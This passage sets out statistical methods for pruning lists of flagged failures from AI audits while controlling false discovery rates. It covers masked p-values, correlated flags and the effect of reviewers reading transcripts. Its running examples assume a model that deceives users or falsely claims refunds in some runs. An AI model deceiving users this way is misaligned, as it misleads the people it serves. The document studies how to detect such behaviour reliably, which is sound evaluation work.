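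*AdaPT-GMM* (Chao and Fithian, 2021) describes two further weaknesses. One is that AdaPT detects too few real failures when many null flags have p-values close to 1, which happens when the true failure rate is far below the tolerated one. Suppose the tolerated rate is 10%, and a scenario that really fails 2% of the time gets 50 runs. Its p-value will be above 0.9 about nine times in ten and above 0.996 more than a quarter of the time. If 100 of the 3,600 null flags are like this, about 28 of them will have masked values below 0.004 and will look like strong evidence. AdaPT's estimate of the false discovery proportion at that threshold is then about 0.14 instead of 0.05, although fewer than 5% of the flags it would report are false.

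The other weakness is that AdaPT lets an auditor protect a favourite flag by never striking it. AdaPT will then report the flag whenever its p-value is below 0.5 and the procedure reports anything at all, which for a null flag can be nearly half the time. STAR is even weaker here, because it reports every flag the auditor refuses to strike, whatever the p-value, as long as pruning stops before the list is empty. The false discovery rate stays below 10% because one bad flag makes little difference to a list of 19 or more, but this guarantee is not evidence for any particular flag.

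Chao and Fithian address all three problems with a lopsided mask. In the version they suggest for cautious users, the auditor can report only flags with p-values of 0.05 or less. The custodian pairs these with p-values between 0.4 and 0.9, a range ten times as wide, so that 0.01 shares its masked value with 0.8. Every other p-value is visible from the start. The estimate becomes

(1 + A) / (10 × R)

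where A is now the number of remaining flags with p-values between 0.4 and 0.9, and R the number with p-values of 0.05 or less. The 10 is there because a null flag is ten times as likely to land in the wider range.

With a 10% target, this version can report a single flag. It ignores p-values above 0.9, so most of the 100 harmless scenarios in the example no longer distort the estimate. A favourite null flag now has at most a 5% chance of being reported. The estimate is also steadier. In the running example, at a masked value of 0.009, A is about 324 and typically varies by chance by about 17, or 5%. Under AdaPT's original mask, A is about 32 and typically varies by 6, or 18%.

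| Target | Shortest STAR list | Shortest AdaPT list | Shortest list with the lopsided mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 20 | 2 |
| 10% | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Auditors would have to choose these settings themselves. By default, the researchers' software allows p-values as high as 0.3 for lists of 3,000 or more, because that tends to produce more discoveries. An audit report that included a flag with a p-value of 0.3 would be hard to defend, even if the list as a whole met its target.

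Chao and Fithian also prove that an auditor who knew the true probabilities would do best to strike next the flag most likely to have the larger of its two possible p-values. In practice, the auditor has to estimate those probabilities with a model. Chao and Fithian's model combines side information with the test results, and it made the most discoveries of any method they compared in 20 of 32 case studies from biology.

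### Pruning toward a list with no false alarms

For the most serious flags, auditors may prefer to control the family-wise error rate. *Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking* (Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman, 2021) adapts masked pruning for this. The main change is that the dividing line, p\*, must be no higher than the target error rate. A p-value below 0.01 is much stronger evidence for an individual flag than one below 0.5.

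Suppose the target is 10% and p\* is 0.01. The custodian then gives a p-value of 0.0001 the same masked value as 0.9901. Let B be the number of remaining flags with p-values of 0.01 or more. The estimated probability of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p\*)^(B + 1)

The auditor stops pruning when this estimate is at most 10% and reports the remaining flags with p-values below 0.01. The estimate is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, when B is 9 and 10.5% when B is 10, so the auditor has to prune until B is 9 or less. Each null flag left on the list is 99 times as likely to be counted in B as to be a false alarm, so when B is small there is probably no false alarm.

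If the auditor in the running example uses masked values alone, B falls to 9 when the largest remaining masked value is about 0.000025. That equals the Bonferroni threshold for 4,000 flags at 10%, so masking alone gives no improvement over Bonferroni. But an auditor who works out that the role-play flags are null and removes them can stop at about 0.000057, more than twice that threshold.

Duan and colleagues tested this on simulated grids of 900 hypotheses with a cluster of 21 real ones. Their procedure found more of the cluster than the Šidák correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni. On a dataset of 33,469 genes from airway cells, with a 10% target, it reported between 1,613 and 1,681 genes, depending on p\*, compared with 1,552 for a rival method that also used side information.

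Auditors can also choose to allow a few false alarms. With p\* at 0.05, an auditor who wants at most a 10% chance of any false alarm must prune until no more than one remaining flag has a p-value of 0.05 or higher. If the auditor accepts one false alarm and wants at most a 10% chance of two or more, pruning can stop with eight such flags left.

### Hiding which transcripts are under test

Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, extend interactive pruning to claims about single items, such as whether one transcript shows deception. Their method instead hides which items are under test and which are examples that people have already labelled. The auditor can see all the features of every remaining item.

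To use it in an audit, people would first label a random sample of flagged transcripts as real or null. The custodian would mix these with the unlabelled flags and shuffle them. The auditor would know which examples people had labelled as real, but wouldn't be able to tell the labelled null transcripts from the unlabelled flags. Each time the auditor struck an item, the custodian would reveal whether it had a label. With m unlabelled flags and n labelled transcripts, k of which the auditor had set aside at the start to train a model, the estimate is

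m / (n − k + 1) × (1 + labelled null transcripts remaining) / (unlabelled flags remaining)

The labelled null transcripts serve the same purpose as the p-values above 0.5. If the auditor can't distinguish them from the null flags under test, both should survive pruning at the same rate. Suppose there are 4,000 flags and 500 labelled transcripts, with none set aside. Each labelled null transcript that survives represents about eight null flags. If 3 of them and 320 unlabelled flags remain, the estimated proportion of false discoveries is 4,000 / 501 × 4 / 320, or just under 10%, and the auditor can report the 320 flags.

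Gui and colleagues prove that this controls the false discovery rate if the labelled and unlabelled items are interchangeable, for example because they are random samples from the same source. The shortest possible list is 80 flags in this example, but it would be 397 with only 100 labelled transcripts.

The features could in principle include the full text of a transcript, so this approach is attractive to auditors who insist on reading the evidence. But the auditor must not be able to recognise the labelled transcripts. Someone who helped label them would therefore be a poor choice of auditor, and a labelled set from last month's version of the model would be a poor choice for the same reason.

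The researchers tested the method on AI outputs, but to select good outputs rather than failures. Two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, answered questions from public datasets, and the task was to select, from a test set of 1,000 answers, those close enough to the correct ones. The interactive method controlled the false discovery rate at the 10% target and selected more of the good answers than a version that fixed its ranking in advance. The advantage was largest when only 100 answers had labels, because the program could learn from labelled examples as it struck them. The advantage grew further when people labelled the struck test answers during the process. Results were similar for AI-written reports on chest X-rays.

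To search for failures, auditors would only need to swap the roles of good and bad outputs, and the theorem would still apply. They could then have people read the transcripts already struck and use those readers' verdicts to decide what to strike next, without weakening the guarantee.

As of December 2026, no published audit of an AI system appears to have used masked pruning to shortlist failures. Some recent audits adapt to the data in other ways. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) looks for evidence that a system's accuracy falls below a chosen level on some of its inputs. In one experiment, a language model extracted details such as housing problems and substance use from 81 clinical notes. The chosen level was 83%, and the model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditing program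 learned to focus on the categories where the model made the most mistakes. The audit produces a single verdict on the system rather than a list of failures to prune.

The audit by Pope and colleagues produces a list by testing hypotheses in sequence as a language model proposes them. It uses a procedure called SAFFRON to select which ones to add to its running summary, and the threshold tightens or relaxes after each test. SAFFRON estimates how many of the hypotheses so far were null from the number of large p-values among them, much as STAR's custodian does. But SAFFRON requires a decision on each hypothesis as it arrives, whereas an auditor using STAR can compare all the flags before removing any.

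## The conditions behind the guarantee, and what correlated flags do to it

The guarantees of AdaPT and STAR hold however poor the auditor's judgment, but they require that the list of flags only shrink and that the p-values of null flags be independent of one another and have a distribution of a certain shape. Flags from AI evaluations can violate all of these conditions, and independence is the hardest to restore. The theorems also limit what the auditor may know, which causes separate problems when reviewers read transcripts.

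### The proof as a game with coins

Masking hides only which side of 0.5 a p-value is on. If a null flag's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then given its masked value, it is equally likely to be on either side.

At any point during pruning, let V be the number of null flags on the list with small p-values and U the number with large ones. If AdaPT stopped at that point, the V flags would be its false alarms. Lei and Fithian's proof tracks the ratio V / (1 + U). Suppose there are two null flags, each independently as likely to have a small p-value as a large one. A quarter of the time both are small and the ratio is 2, half the time one is small and the ratio is 1/2, and otherwise the ratio is 0. The average is 0.75. With m such flags, the average is 1 − 0.5^m, which is always below 1.

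Striking a flag doesn't raise this average. Suppose three large and two small null flags remain, so the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. The auditor may know these totals but not which flag is which, so any null flag the auditor strikes has a 3/5 chance of being large. The ratio becomes 2/3 if the flag is large and 1/4 if it is small. The average is 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.5, the same as before. The average stays the same for any numbers of large and small null flags, except that when no large ones remain, striking a null flag lowers the ratio.

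The auditor's choices also affect when pruning stops. By the optional-stopping theorem, a gambler in a fair game can't improve the average result by choosing when to leave, as long as the choice depends only on what has already happened. The ratio therefore still averages at most 1 when pruning stops.

If AdaPT stops with R flags to report, then

FDP = V / R = (1 + U) / R × V / (1 + U)

The custodian's estimate is (1 + A) / R, where A counts every remaining flag with a large p-value, real or null. U counts only the null ones, so A is at least as large as U. Pruning stops only when the estimate is at most α, so (1 + U) / R is also at most α. The false discovery proportion, V / R, is that ratio times V / (1 + U), which averages at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α. The proof for STAR replaces V / (1 + U) with (1 + U + V) / (1 + U), which averages at most 2, and the doubling in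 STAR's estimate cancels that 2.

The guarantee still holds when null flags are biased toward "large", but it weakens when they are biased toward "small". A null flag that is large 80% of the time behaves as if it were fixed at "large" with probability 60% and decided by a fair coin otherwise, and flags fixed at "large" only make the estimate more cautious. If every null flag has a probability of at least ρ of being large, whatever its masked value, the lemma behind Lei and Fithian's theorem limits AdaPT's false discovery rate to α × (1/ρ − 1). With ρ = 0.4, a 10% target becomes 15%. In the earlier example of a benign set built from short chats, null flags from long tasks had p-values of 0.01 or less ten times as often as they should. If their large p-values were as common as usual, ρ would be about 1/11 and the limit would be 100%, which any procedure meets.

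The exact theorem for AdaPT guarantees a false discovery rate of at most α, a target fixed in advance, under two conditions. The p-values of null flags must be independent of one another and of the p-values of real flags, and each null p-value must be either uniform or "mirror-conservative", a condition explained below. Lei and colleagues prove the same guarantee for STAR if the p-values are independent in this sense, given the side information, and each null p-value has a non-decreasing density, meaning that larger values are never less likely than smaller ones. Both guarantees hold whatever masked values the auditor sees, because the false discovery rate is averaged over the hidden sides alone. Real flags may depend on one another in any way.

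### Valid p-values that the mask can't hide

With independent flags, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure only requires that small p-values be rare among null flags, but masking requires more. Lei and Fithian give the example of a null p-value that is 0.1 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. This p-value is valid, since it is 0.1 or less only 10% of the time. But 0.1 shares its masked value with 0.9, which never occurs, so a null flag with a masked value of 0.1 always has a p-value of 0.1.

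Suppose an audit has 1,000 null flags of this kind. About 900 have a masked value of 0. The auditor strikes a few of them, sees that their p-values were all 1, and strikes the rest. That leaves 100 flags with p-values of 0.1 and none above 0.5. AdaPT's estimate is 1/100, so the auditor reports 100 false alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target would report nothing, because its limit for the 100th p-value is 0.01.

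Mirror-conservatism rules this out by requiring that, for any range of values below 0.5, a null p-value falls in the mirror image of that range above 0.5 at least as often as in the range itself. A null p-value with a non-decreasing density is both valid and mirror-conservative, but a mirror-conservative p-value need not be valid. For example, if null p-values are 0 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, AdaPT still controls the false discovery rate, but Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't.

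P-values based on a few runs often fail this condition. Suppose a scenario fails at exactly the tolerated rate of 10%, and auditors run it 20 times.

| Failures in 20 runs | Probability | Binomial p-value | Masked value | Range of the randomised p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.878 to 1 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 0.878 | 0.122 | 0.608 to 0.878 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 0.608 | 0.392 | 0.323 to 0.608 |
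| 3 | 19.0% | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.133 to 0.323 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.043 to 0.133 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.011 to 0.043 |
| 6 | 0.9% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.011 |

Each masked value has only one possible source, so anyone who knows the number of runs and the tolerated rate can work out the p-value. In the running example, an auditor could use this to keep only the flags with five or more failures. That list has about 305 real flags and 155 null ones, so a third of it is false, but no p-value on it is above 0.5 and AdaPT's estimate is 1/460. An auditor who kept the smallest masked values without working out the p-values would report nothing, because the estimate would never fall to 10%. About 438 null flags had no failures, so their masked value is 0 and they would stay on the list until the end.

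The remedy is to randomise the p-value, as in the last column. If the model fails x times, the custodian draws a random number between the probability of more than x failures and the probability of x or more. At the tolerated rate, this p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. Lei and Fithian prove that it is mirror-conservative at any lower rate, and its density is also non-decreasing, as STAR requires. For example, at a true rate of 5%, six failures are only a thirtieth as likely as at 10%, while no failures are about three times as likely. The drawback is that two flags with six failures each can get different p-values by chance. The custodian must draw only once for each flag, and auditors can't ask for another draw.

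Permutation p-values are mirror-conservative if no two shuffles tie, because they are then spread evenly over a regular grid. The same is true of individual conformal p-values. But ties are common when each shuffle produces only a few failures, or when a judge uses only ten scores. In those cases, the custodian should break ties at random.

### Why nobody may add flags midway

An auditor who could restore struck flags would strike every flag, look at the revealed p-values, and bring back the flags with small ones.

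Adding new flags during pruning causes the same problem, even if the custodian masks their p-values. Suppose the tested model is clean and the auditor adds null flags one at a time. The custodian updates the estimate after each addition, and the change shows whether the new p-value is above or below 0.5. The auditor strikes the flags with large p-values and keeps the others. After about 20 additions, the list has ten null flags, all with small p-values. AdaPT's estimate is then 1/10, although all ten flags the auditor reports are false alarms.

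This restriction is awkward for AI audits because reading one flag often suggests another. Splitting a flag into narrower claims counts as adding flags, since each claim has its own p-value. Ordering more runs and recalculating a p-value also breaks the rules, because it gives the auditor information that should have stayed hidden. Auditors should finalize the list of flags, their wording and their p-values before pruning begins, and save later ideas for a separate audit with new data.

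### Fifty copies of one false alarm

Independence fails when several flags draw on the same evidence. A judge model may score one transcript on a dozen dimensions, so one odd conversation can raise flags for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking at once. Two claims about a scenario, one broad and one narrow, may use the same 20 runs. A judge can also misread a harmless phrase as evasive, which raises the score of every transcript that contains it. If the model would use the phrase in every repetition of the audit, the p-values are also biased.

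Adding more judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two to two and a half independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. These results show that judges share mistakes about the same item, but they don't directly measure how strongly different flags in an audit are correlated.

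The most extreme kind of dependence is duplication. Suppose a clean model produces 50 copies of one null flag, all with the same p-value, and the auditor prunes everything else. A single coin flip then determines all 50 hidden sides. Half the time, all 50 p-values are large and the auditor reports nothing. The other half, all 50 are small, AdaPT's estimate is 1/50, and the auditor reports 50 false alarms. The false discovery rate is therefore 50%, not the target of 10%. If the 50 null flags were independent, the chance of enough small p-values for the whole list to pass would be about 2 in 100 billion. At a 10% target, ten copies are enough to cause this problem with AdaPT, and 19 are enough with STAR.

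The damage is smaller when there are many real flags. In the running example, suppose 50 of the 3,600 null flags are copies with a masked value of 0.005, and the auditor prunes to a masked value of 0.009. If the copies' p-values are small, AdaPT reports 402 flags and estimates that 8% are null, but the actual number is 82 (20%). If their p-values are large, the estimate is 24%, and the auditor has to remove the copies before AdaPT can report the usual list, of which 9% is null. Averaged over the two cases, about 15% of the reported flags are null.

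An auditor who learns from struck flags can make this much worse. Suppose the tested model is clean, and its 3,600 null flags are 72 groups of 50 copies. The auditor strikes one flag from each group, which reveals the p-value of the other 49. About 36 groups have large p-values, so the auditor strikes the rest of those groups too. The remaining 1,764 flags all have small p-values and are all false, but AdaPT estimates their false discovery proportion as 1/1,764. Benjamini–Hochberg would report nothing in at least 90% of such audits. The lopsided mask that Chao and Fithian suggest makes each masked group ten times as likely to have a large p-value as a small one, but one struck copy would still reveal the rest.

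An auditor could do this without trying to cheat, and a program that estimates which topics have real failures from the p-values revealed so far would do it automatically. Lei and Fithian warn that AdaPT treats random effects shared by related hypotheses as "signal to discover", and that it doesn't control the false discovery rate for dependent p-values unless it is modified.

In simulations by Lei and colleagues, STAR kept the false discovery rate within the target for all three list structures they tried, both when every pair of test results had a correlation of 0.5 and when the correlations were slightly negative. They conclude that STAR is safe when correlations aren't high, but they have no proof and call dependence an important open problem. Audits with clusters of related flags are probably riskier, because the positive correlation in these simulations came from one random shift shared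 by the whole list, so pruning couldn't exploit differences between groups.

### One benign set behind every p-value

Conformal p-values that share a benign set are always dependent, because an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between the p-values of any two null flags is 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of benign transcripts. With 499 benign transcripts, the correlation is only 0.002, but it affects every pair. This matters for Fisher's combination test, which combines all the p-values to test whether anything is wrong. By Bates and colleagues' formula, with 3,600 null flags and 499 benign transcripts, the test would give a false alarm about 28% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

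The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still has its usual guarantee when applied to conformal p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that a larger conformal p-value for one null flag never makes larger p-values for the others less likely, a kind of positive dependence which is enough for the guarantee to hold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* presents the same result. Bates and colleagues also prove that conformal p-values work with Storey's correction, a more powerful version of Benjamini–Hochberg that estimates the number of null flags from the large p-values. Positive dependence in general can invalidate that version. All these guarantees are averages over possible benign sets.

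Neither result covers masked pruning, and the hidden sides of the null flags are not independent of one another. With 499 benign transcripts there are 500 possible p-values, each corresponding to a gap between neighbouring benign scores or to one of the two ends. A masked value of 0.004 hides whether the p-value is 0.004 or 0.996. If the gap for 0.004 is wider than the gap for 0.996, more null flags will land in it. So if an auditor strikes a null flag with that masked value and sees that its p-value was small, the next null flag with the same masked value has a 2/3 chance of being small too. About 14 of the 3,600 null flags share each masked value, so an auditor could strike a few at each value and learn which others to keep. Giving every flag its own benign set would remove the problem, but 4,000 flags would need about two million transcripts confirmed as harmless.

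The more cautious p-values that Bates and colleagues propose do not solve this problem either. For a given benign set, these p-values are independent across flags, which is enough for Benjamini–Hochberg if they are valid for that set. But the proof shows only ordinary validity. In one version with 1,000 benign transcripts, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and every p-value above about 0.5 becomes 1. A masked value of 0.038 can then only come from a p-value of 0.038, as in the counterexample with 0.1 and 1.

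For claims about single transcripts, Gui and colleagues' method is a better answer. It hides which transcripts people have labelled, so the theorem relies on the random draw of those transcripts and doesn't need independent p-values. If people label a random sample from the finished list, the guarantee holds even when the list is full of copies. Suppose a list of 4,500 flags includes 50 copies of one null transcript, and people label 500 flags at random. About five or six of the copies will be among them. If the auditor strikes everything except the copies, the labelled copies push the estimated false share above 100%, so the auditor can't report the others. The main drawback is that people have to label 500 flags.

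### Merging copies, or correcting for any dependence

The simplest way to handle copies is to merge them into one flag before testing, so that 50 copies count only once. The auditors must decide what counts as a copy without looking at the p-values, for example by grouping all the flags that come from one transcript or one seed instruction. To get a single p-value for each group, they can pick one of its flags at random and use that flag's p-value, or run a new test of the merged claim.

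Auditors can't use the smallest p-value in the group. If the 50 flags are null and independent, the smallest p-value is 0.05 or less 92% of the time. Multiplying it by 50 and capping the result at 1 makes it valid under any dependence, but it can still fail the mirror condition. In the same example, the result is more than twice as likely to be close to 0.01 as close to 0.99.

Merging shortens the list and loses detail, because a merged flag may not show which version of a scenario causes the failure. If the 400 real flags in the running example were 50 copies each of eight failures, merging would leave only eight real flags, too few for AdaPT or STAR to report at a 10% target without including false ones. But the unmerged list of 400 would have exaggerated what the audit found. Copies of real failures don't invalidate the theorem, but at a 10% target, 50 copies of one real failure leave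 room for about five false alarms. Merging can't remove dependence that the auditors don't know about, such as a judge's quirk that affects many scenarios.

If auditors can't tell which flags are related, they can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with α divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 4,000 flags the sum is about 8.87, so a 10% target becomes 1.13%. Using this lower target keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10% under any dependence between the p-values. The sum grows slowly, reaching 9.09 for 5,000 flags. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, note that this factor can't be improved in general, although it is stricter than necessary for many kinds of dependence.

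Suppose 65% of the real flags in the running example have p-values below 0.00074. The corrected procedure then reports about 263 flags, of which about 3 are null. Benjamini–Hochberg without the correction reported about 350, including 320 real ones, so the procedure that protects against every kind of dependence misses about 60 real failures that the uncorrected one found. If the dependence is positive, as with conformal p-values that share a benign set, the correction is unnecessary and the auditors lose those 60 without needing to.

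Dividing α by 8.87 doesn't repair masked pruning. With the resulting target of 1.13%, AdaPT can still report a block of 89 null copies half the time, since its estimate is 1/89, or 1.12%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction avoids this because it uses the known number of flags, 4,000, rather than estimating the number of null flags from the hidden sides.

The correction can also protect auditors who prune before applying it. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would need conditions on both the dependence between flags and how the auditors chose which to keep, but Wang and Ramdas explain that the correction makes these conditions unnecessary. The auditors must still divide by all 4,000 flags, so they compare the kth smallest surviving p-value with k × 0.0113 / 4,000. The more flags they prune, the stricter the limit on the largest surviving p-value. That limit is 0.00074 if 263 flags survive, but 0.00017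 if only 60 do.

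## What breaks when reviewers read the raw evidence

Under the STAR theorem of Lei and colleagues, an auditor doing masked pruning may base each decision to strike a flag only on the side information, the masked p-values, the full p-values of struck flags and the custodian's running estimate. This excludes the transcripts of the remaining flags, which auditors usually want to read and often should. If they do read them, the theorem no longer covers their shortlist.

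Reading the raw evidence can affect an audit in three ways. It can reveal which side of 0.5 a masked p-value is on, lead the reviewer to a verdict that makes the p-value unnecessary, or change what the auditors are looking for.

### Guessing the hidden side

Suppose a flag means that a model deceives users in more than 10% of runs of one scenario. The custodian has 20 runs and shows the auditor a masked value of 0.01, which means the p-value is either 0.01 or 0.99. If it is 0.01, the model deceived the user in six of the runs, and if it is 0.99, the model never did. An auditor who opens the transcripts will soon know which p-value is the real one.

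Flags about single transcripts are no safer. A conformal p-value of 0.01 means that the judge scored the transcript above nearly all the benign ones, and 0.99 means that nearly all the benign ones scored at least as high. A reader will often be able to tell these two kinds of transcript apart. The hidden side is harder to guess when the masked value is near 0.5, but auditors tend to strike those flags early. The flags that stay longest have the smallest masked values, so their hidden sides are the easiest to guess.

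In the extreme case, the tested model is clean and all 1,000 flags are null. About 500 have p-values above 0.5, and a reader who recognises them removes them all. STAR's estimate is then (2 + 2 × 0) / (1 + 500) = 2/501, or about 0.4%. Pruning stops, and the auditor reports the remaining 500 flags, all of which are false.

The proof fails because striking null flags can now raise the average of V / (1 + U), where V and U count the null flags with small and large p-values. In the earlier example, three null flags with large p-values and two with small ones are left, so the ratio is 2/4. A reader who can tell the two kinds apart strikes the three with large p-values one by one, raising the ratio to 2/3, then 1, then 2.

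This can happen even when the list contains real failures. In the running example, pruning by masked value alone to 0.053 leaves 340 real flags and 382 null ones, and STAR's estimate of the false share is 53%. If a reader then strikes the 191 null flags with large p-values, the estimate falls to 2/532, or 0.4%, but 36% of the remaining flags are false.

Readers are rarely that accurate, but a partial leak can be enough. Suppose a reader guesses the hidden side correctly 80% of the time and removes every flag that seems to have a large p-value. The reader then reviews the remaining flags using a new, independent clue, such as the tool calls after the final messages.

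| Passes through the list | Null flags left with p below 0.5 | Null flags left with p above 0.5 | STAR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 320 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 256 | 4 | 0.04 |

With a 10% target, pruning stops during the third pass, and every reported flag is false. AdaPT would stop sooner, because its estimate after two passes is 21/320, or about 0.07. This happens only if the clues are independent, since checking the same clue three times would leave the list as it was after the first pass.

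The lemma by Lei and Fithian about biased null flags also limits the harm from a single weak clue. If the hidden sides are still independent given everything the auditor knows, and each null flag has at least a probability ρ of being large, STAR's false discovery rate is at most α / (2ρ). After one clue with 80% accuracy, a flag that looks small still has a 20% chance of being large, so ρ is 0.2 and the limit for a 10% target is 25%. After two such clues, ρ is 1/17 and the limit is 85%. After three, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

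The value of ρ depends on the flag that the reader can guess best, so average accuracy can be misleading. A reader who is certain about 600 of the 1,000 flags and tosses a coin for the other 400 is also right 80% of the time. But by keeping only the 300 flags they know have small p-values, this reader brings STAR's estimate to 2/301, or 0.7%, in one pass.

Studies comparing human readers with automated detectors give a rough idea of how accurate such guesses might be. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), human labels matched an automated detector's in 80 of 97 cases, or 82%. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents at work and agreed with 95.7% of the annotations. If a reader could guess hidden sides that well, a single pass over 1,000 null flags would bring STAR's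 estimate to 0.09. But neither study asked people to guess p-values, and null flags may be harder to read than typical cases.

### When a verdict replaces the test

If a flag concerns one transcript, a reviewer can read the transcript and decide whether the flag is right. The p-value then hardly matters, because if the model lied to the customer, the flag is correct whether its p-value is 0.01 or 0.3. But the accuracy of the shortlist then depends on the accuracy of the reviewers, which theorems about p-values don't cover. Even careful readers can differ. The three experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* agreed with one another 92.6% of the time.

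When a shortlist is too long to read in full, auditors can estimate its false share from a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 100 randomly chosen flags and judge 8 of them false. The estimated false share is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 15.2%, so the auditors can't conclude that the true share is below 10%. If the true share were 10%, a sample of 100 would contain five or fewer false flags 5.8% of the time, and four or fewer 2.4% of the time. The auditors can therefore claim with 95% confidence that less than 10% of the list is false only if they find at most four false flags. If they find none, they can claim with the same confidence that less than about 3% of the list is false.

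Unlike masked pruning, this method limits the false share of the actual shortlist, rather than an average over imagined repetitions of the audit. It also works however the auditors pruned the list, even if they read all the evidence and many flags are near-copies of each other, because it relies only on the sample being drawn at random. The auditors must finish the list before drawing the sample. If they use the verdicts to prune further, for example by dropping a topic in which several sampled flags were false, they need a new sample to measure what is left.

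The sample also has to be random. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers re-read a 10% sample of the items a judge model had graded, without seeing its verdicts. The researcher upheld 16.4% of the flags in one category, with an interval of 8.9% to 28.3%, so most flags of that kind were false alarms. But the file was sorted by category, so the sample contained no items from the other categories. In another task, the sample happened to contain a higher proportion of real cases than the full set. Shuffling the files first would have avoided both problems.

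A simple random sample can also include too few flags from a small, unreliable group to show how often they are false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, and a panel judged which of their flags were clearly false. Among the leading systems, the panel rejected 30% of the flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers, but only 3% of flags about general issues. Suppose a shortlist has 350 flags, with 50 from an unreliable group where 30% are false and 300 from a reliable group where 3% are false. About 24 flags, or 7%, are false overall. A random sample of 100 would include only about 14 from the unreliable group. The auditors would do better to read all 50 of those and 50 of the others, then weight each group's result by its size to estimate the overall rate.

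The sample measures how many flags the reviewers reject, which may differ from how many are false. If reviewers never reject a real flag but recognise only half of the false ones, 8 rejections in 100 suggest that 16% of the flags are false. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this bias.

Reading flagged transcripts can't confirm a claim about the model's general behaviour. Suppose a scanner flags 100 transcripts that look like lies, and reviewers find that the model lied in all of them. The auditors still don't know how often the model lies, because the scanner left out the transcripts that didn't look like lies. To find out, they need to count lies in a set of runs selected without regard to their results.

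### When reading changes the question

Reviewers often revise their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and describes it in people grading language model outputs. Five participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to do. For example, after noticing that the number of proper nouns varied between responses, participants wanted to require that most of the listed entities be proper nouns, rather than all of them. Although they needed criteria to grade, they also had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same tendency in language models, so using an AI auditor doesn't avoid the problem.

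A small change to the rubric can turn weak evidence into an apparent finding. In the earlier refund example, auditors tolerate false refund claims in 2% of conversations. Suppose the model makes such claims in 2 of 50 new runs, which gives a p-value of 0.26. A reviewer then reads the runs, finds two more in which the model said a refund was "on its way" before issuing one, and decides to count them too. With 4 failures in 50 runs, the p-value falls to 0.018. The new rubric may be better, but the reviewer chose it because it fitted these transcripts. The auditors also set the 2% tolerance for a narrower kind of failure.

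Redefining a flag can also change how many flags are false. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judge models notice when an answer repeats a false claim planted by the researchers. Some judges flagged answers that had avoided the claim, which counted as false positives. Human reviewers checked 25 of these and found a different, real error in 22. The original label was wrong in another two, and one case was unclear. At least 22 of the 25 flags were therefore false alarms if a flag means that the answer repeats the planted claim, but the reviewers confirmed no false alarms if it means that the answer contains any error.

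Auditors shouldn't prevent these revisions altogether, since this is how they discover failures nobody anticipated. But they need to finalize the rubric and its tolerated rate before they test it on runs they haven't read.

### Whether more information leads to better pruning

An auditor could do worse by reading more. This may seem strange, because free information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average, and a good reader should recognise many false alarms that a masked p-value can't reveal.

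Suppose a skilled reader takes over in the running example when 340 real flags and 382 null flags remain. The reader mistakenly strikes 5% of the real flags. They also strike 90% of the null flags with large p-values, because those transcripts look harmless, but only half of the null flags with small p-values, because those transcripts look more suspicious.

| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
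| Real flags | 340 | 323 |
| Null flags with p below 0.5 | 191 | 96 |
| Null flags with p above 0.5 | 191 | 19 |
| Actual false share | 53% | 26% |
| STAR's estimate | 53% | 9% |

Reading the raw evidence made the list much better, as the objection predicts, but it lowered the estimated share of false flags far more than the actual share. With a 10% target, the auditor would now stop and report 438 flags, of which 115 (26%) are false. Using masked pruning without reading, the auditor reported 329 flags, of which 29 (9%) were false.

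STAR's estimate depends on the null flags with large p-values, and a competent reader removes those first. The estimate would stay accurate only if the reader removed null flags with small and large p-values equally often, which is unlikely because the reader's impression and the p-value come from the same transcripts. Reading the transcripts can therefore produce a better list, but STAR's guarantee no longer holds. An auditor who can judge transcripts well should probably still read them, then either measure the false discoveries in the final list with a random sample or use a bound that remains valid when the reader has seen all the evidence.

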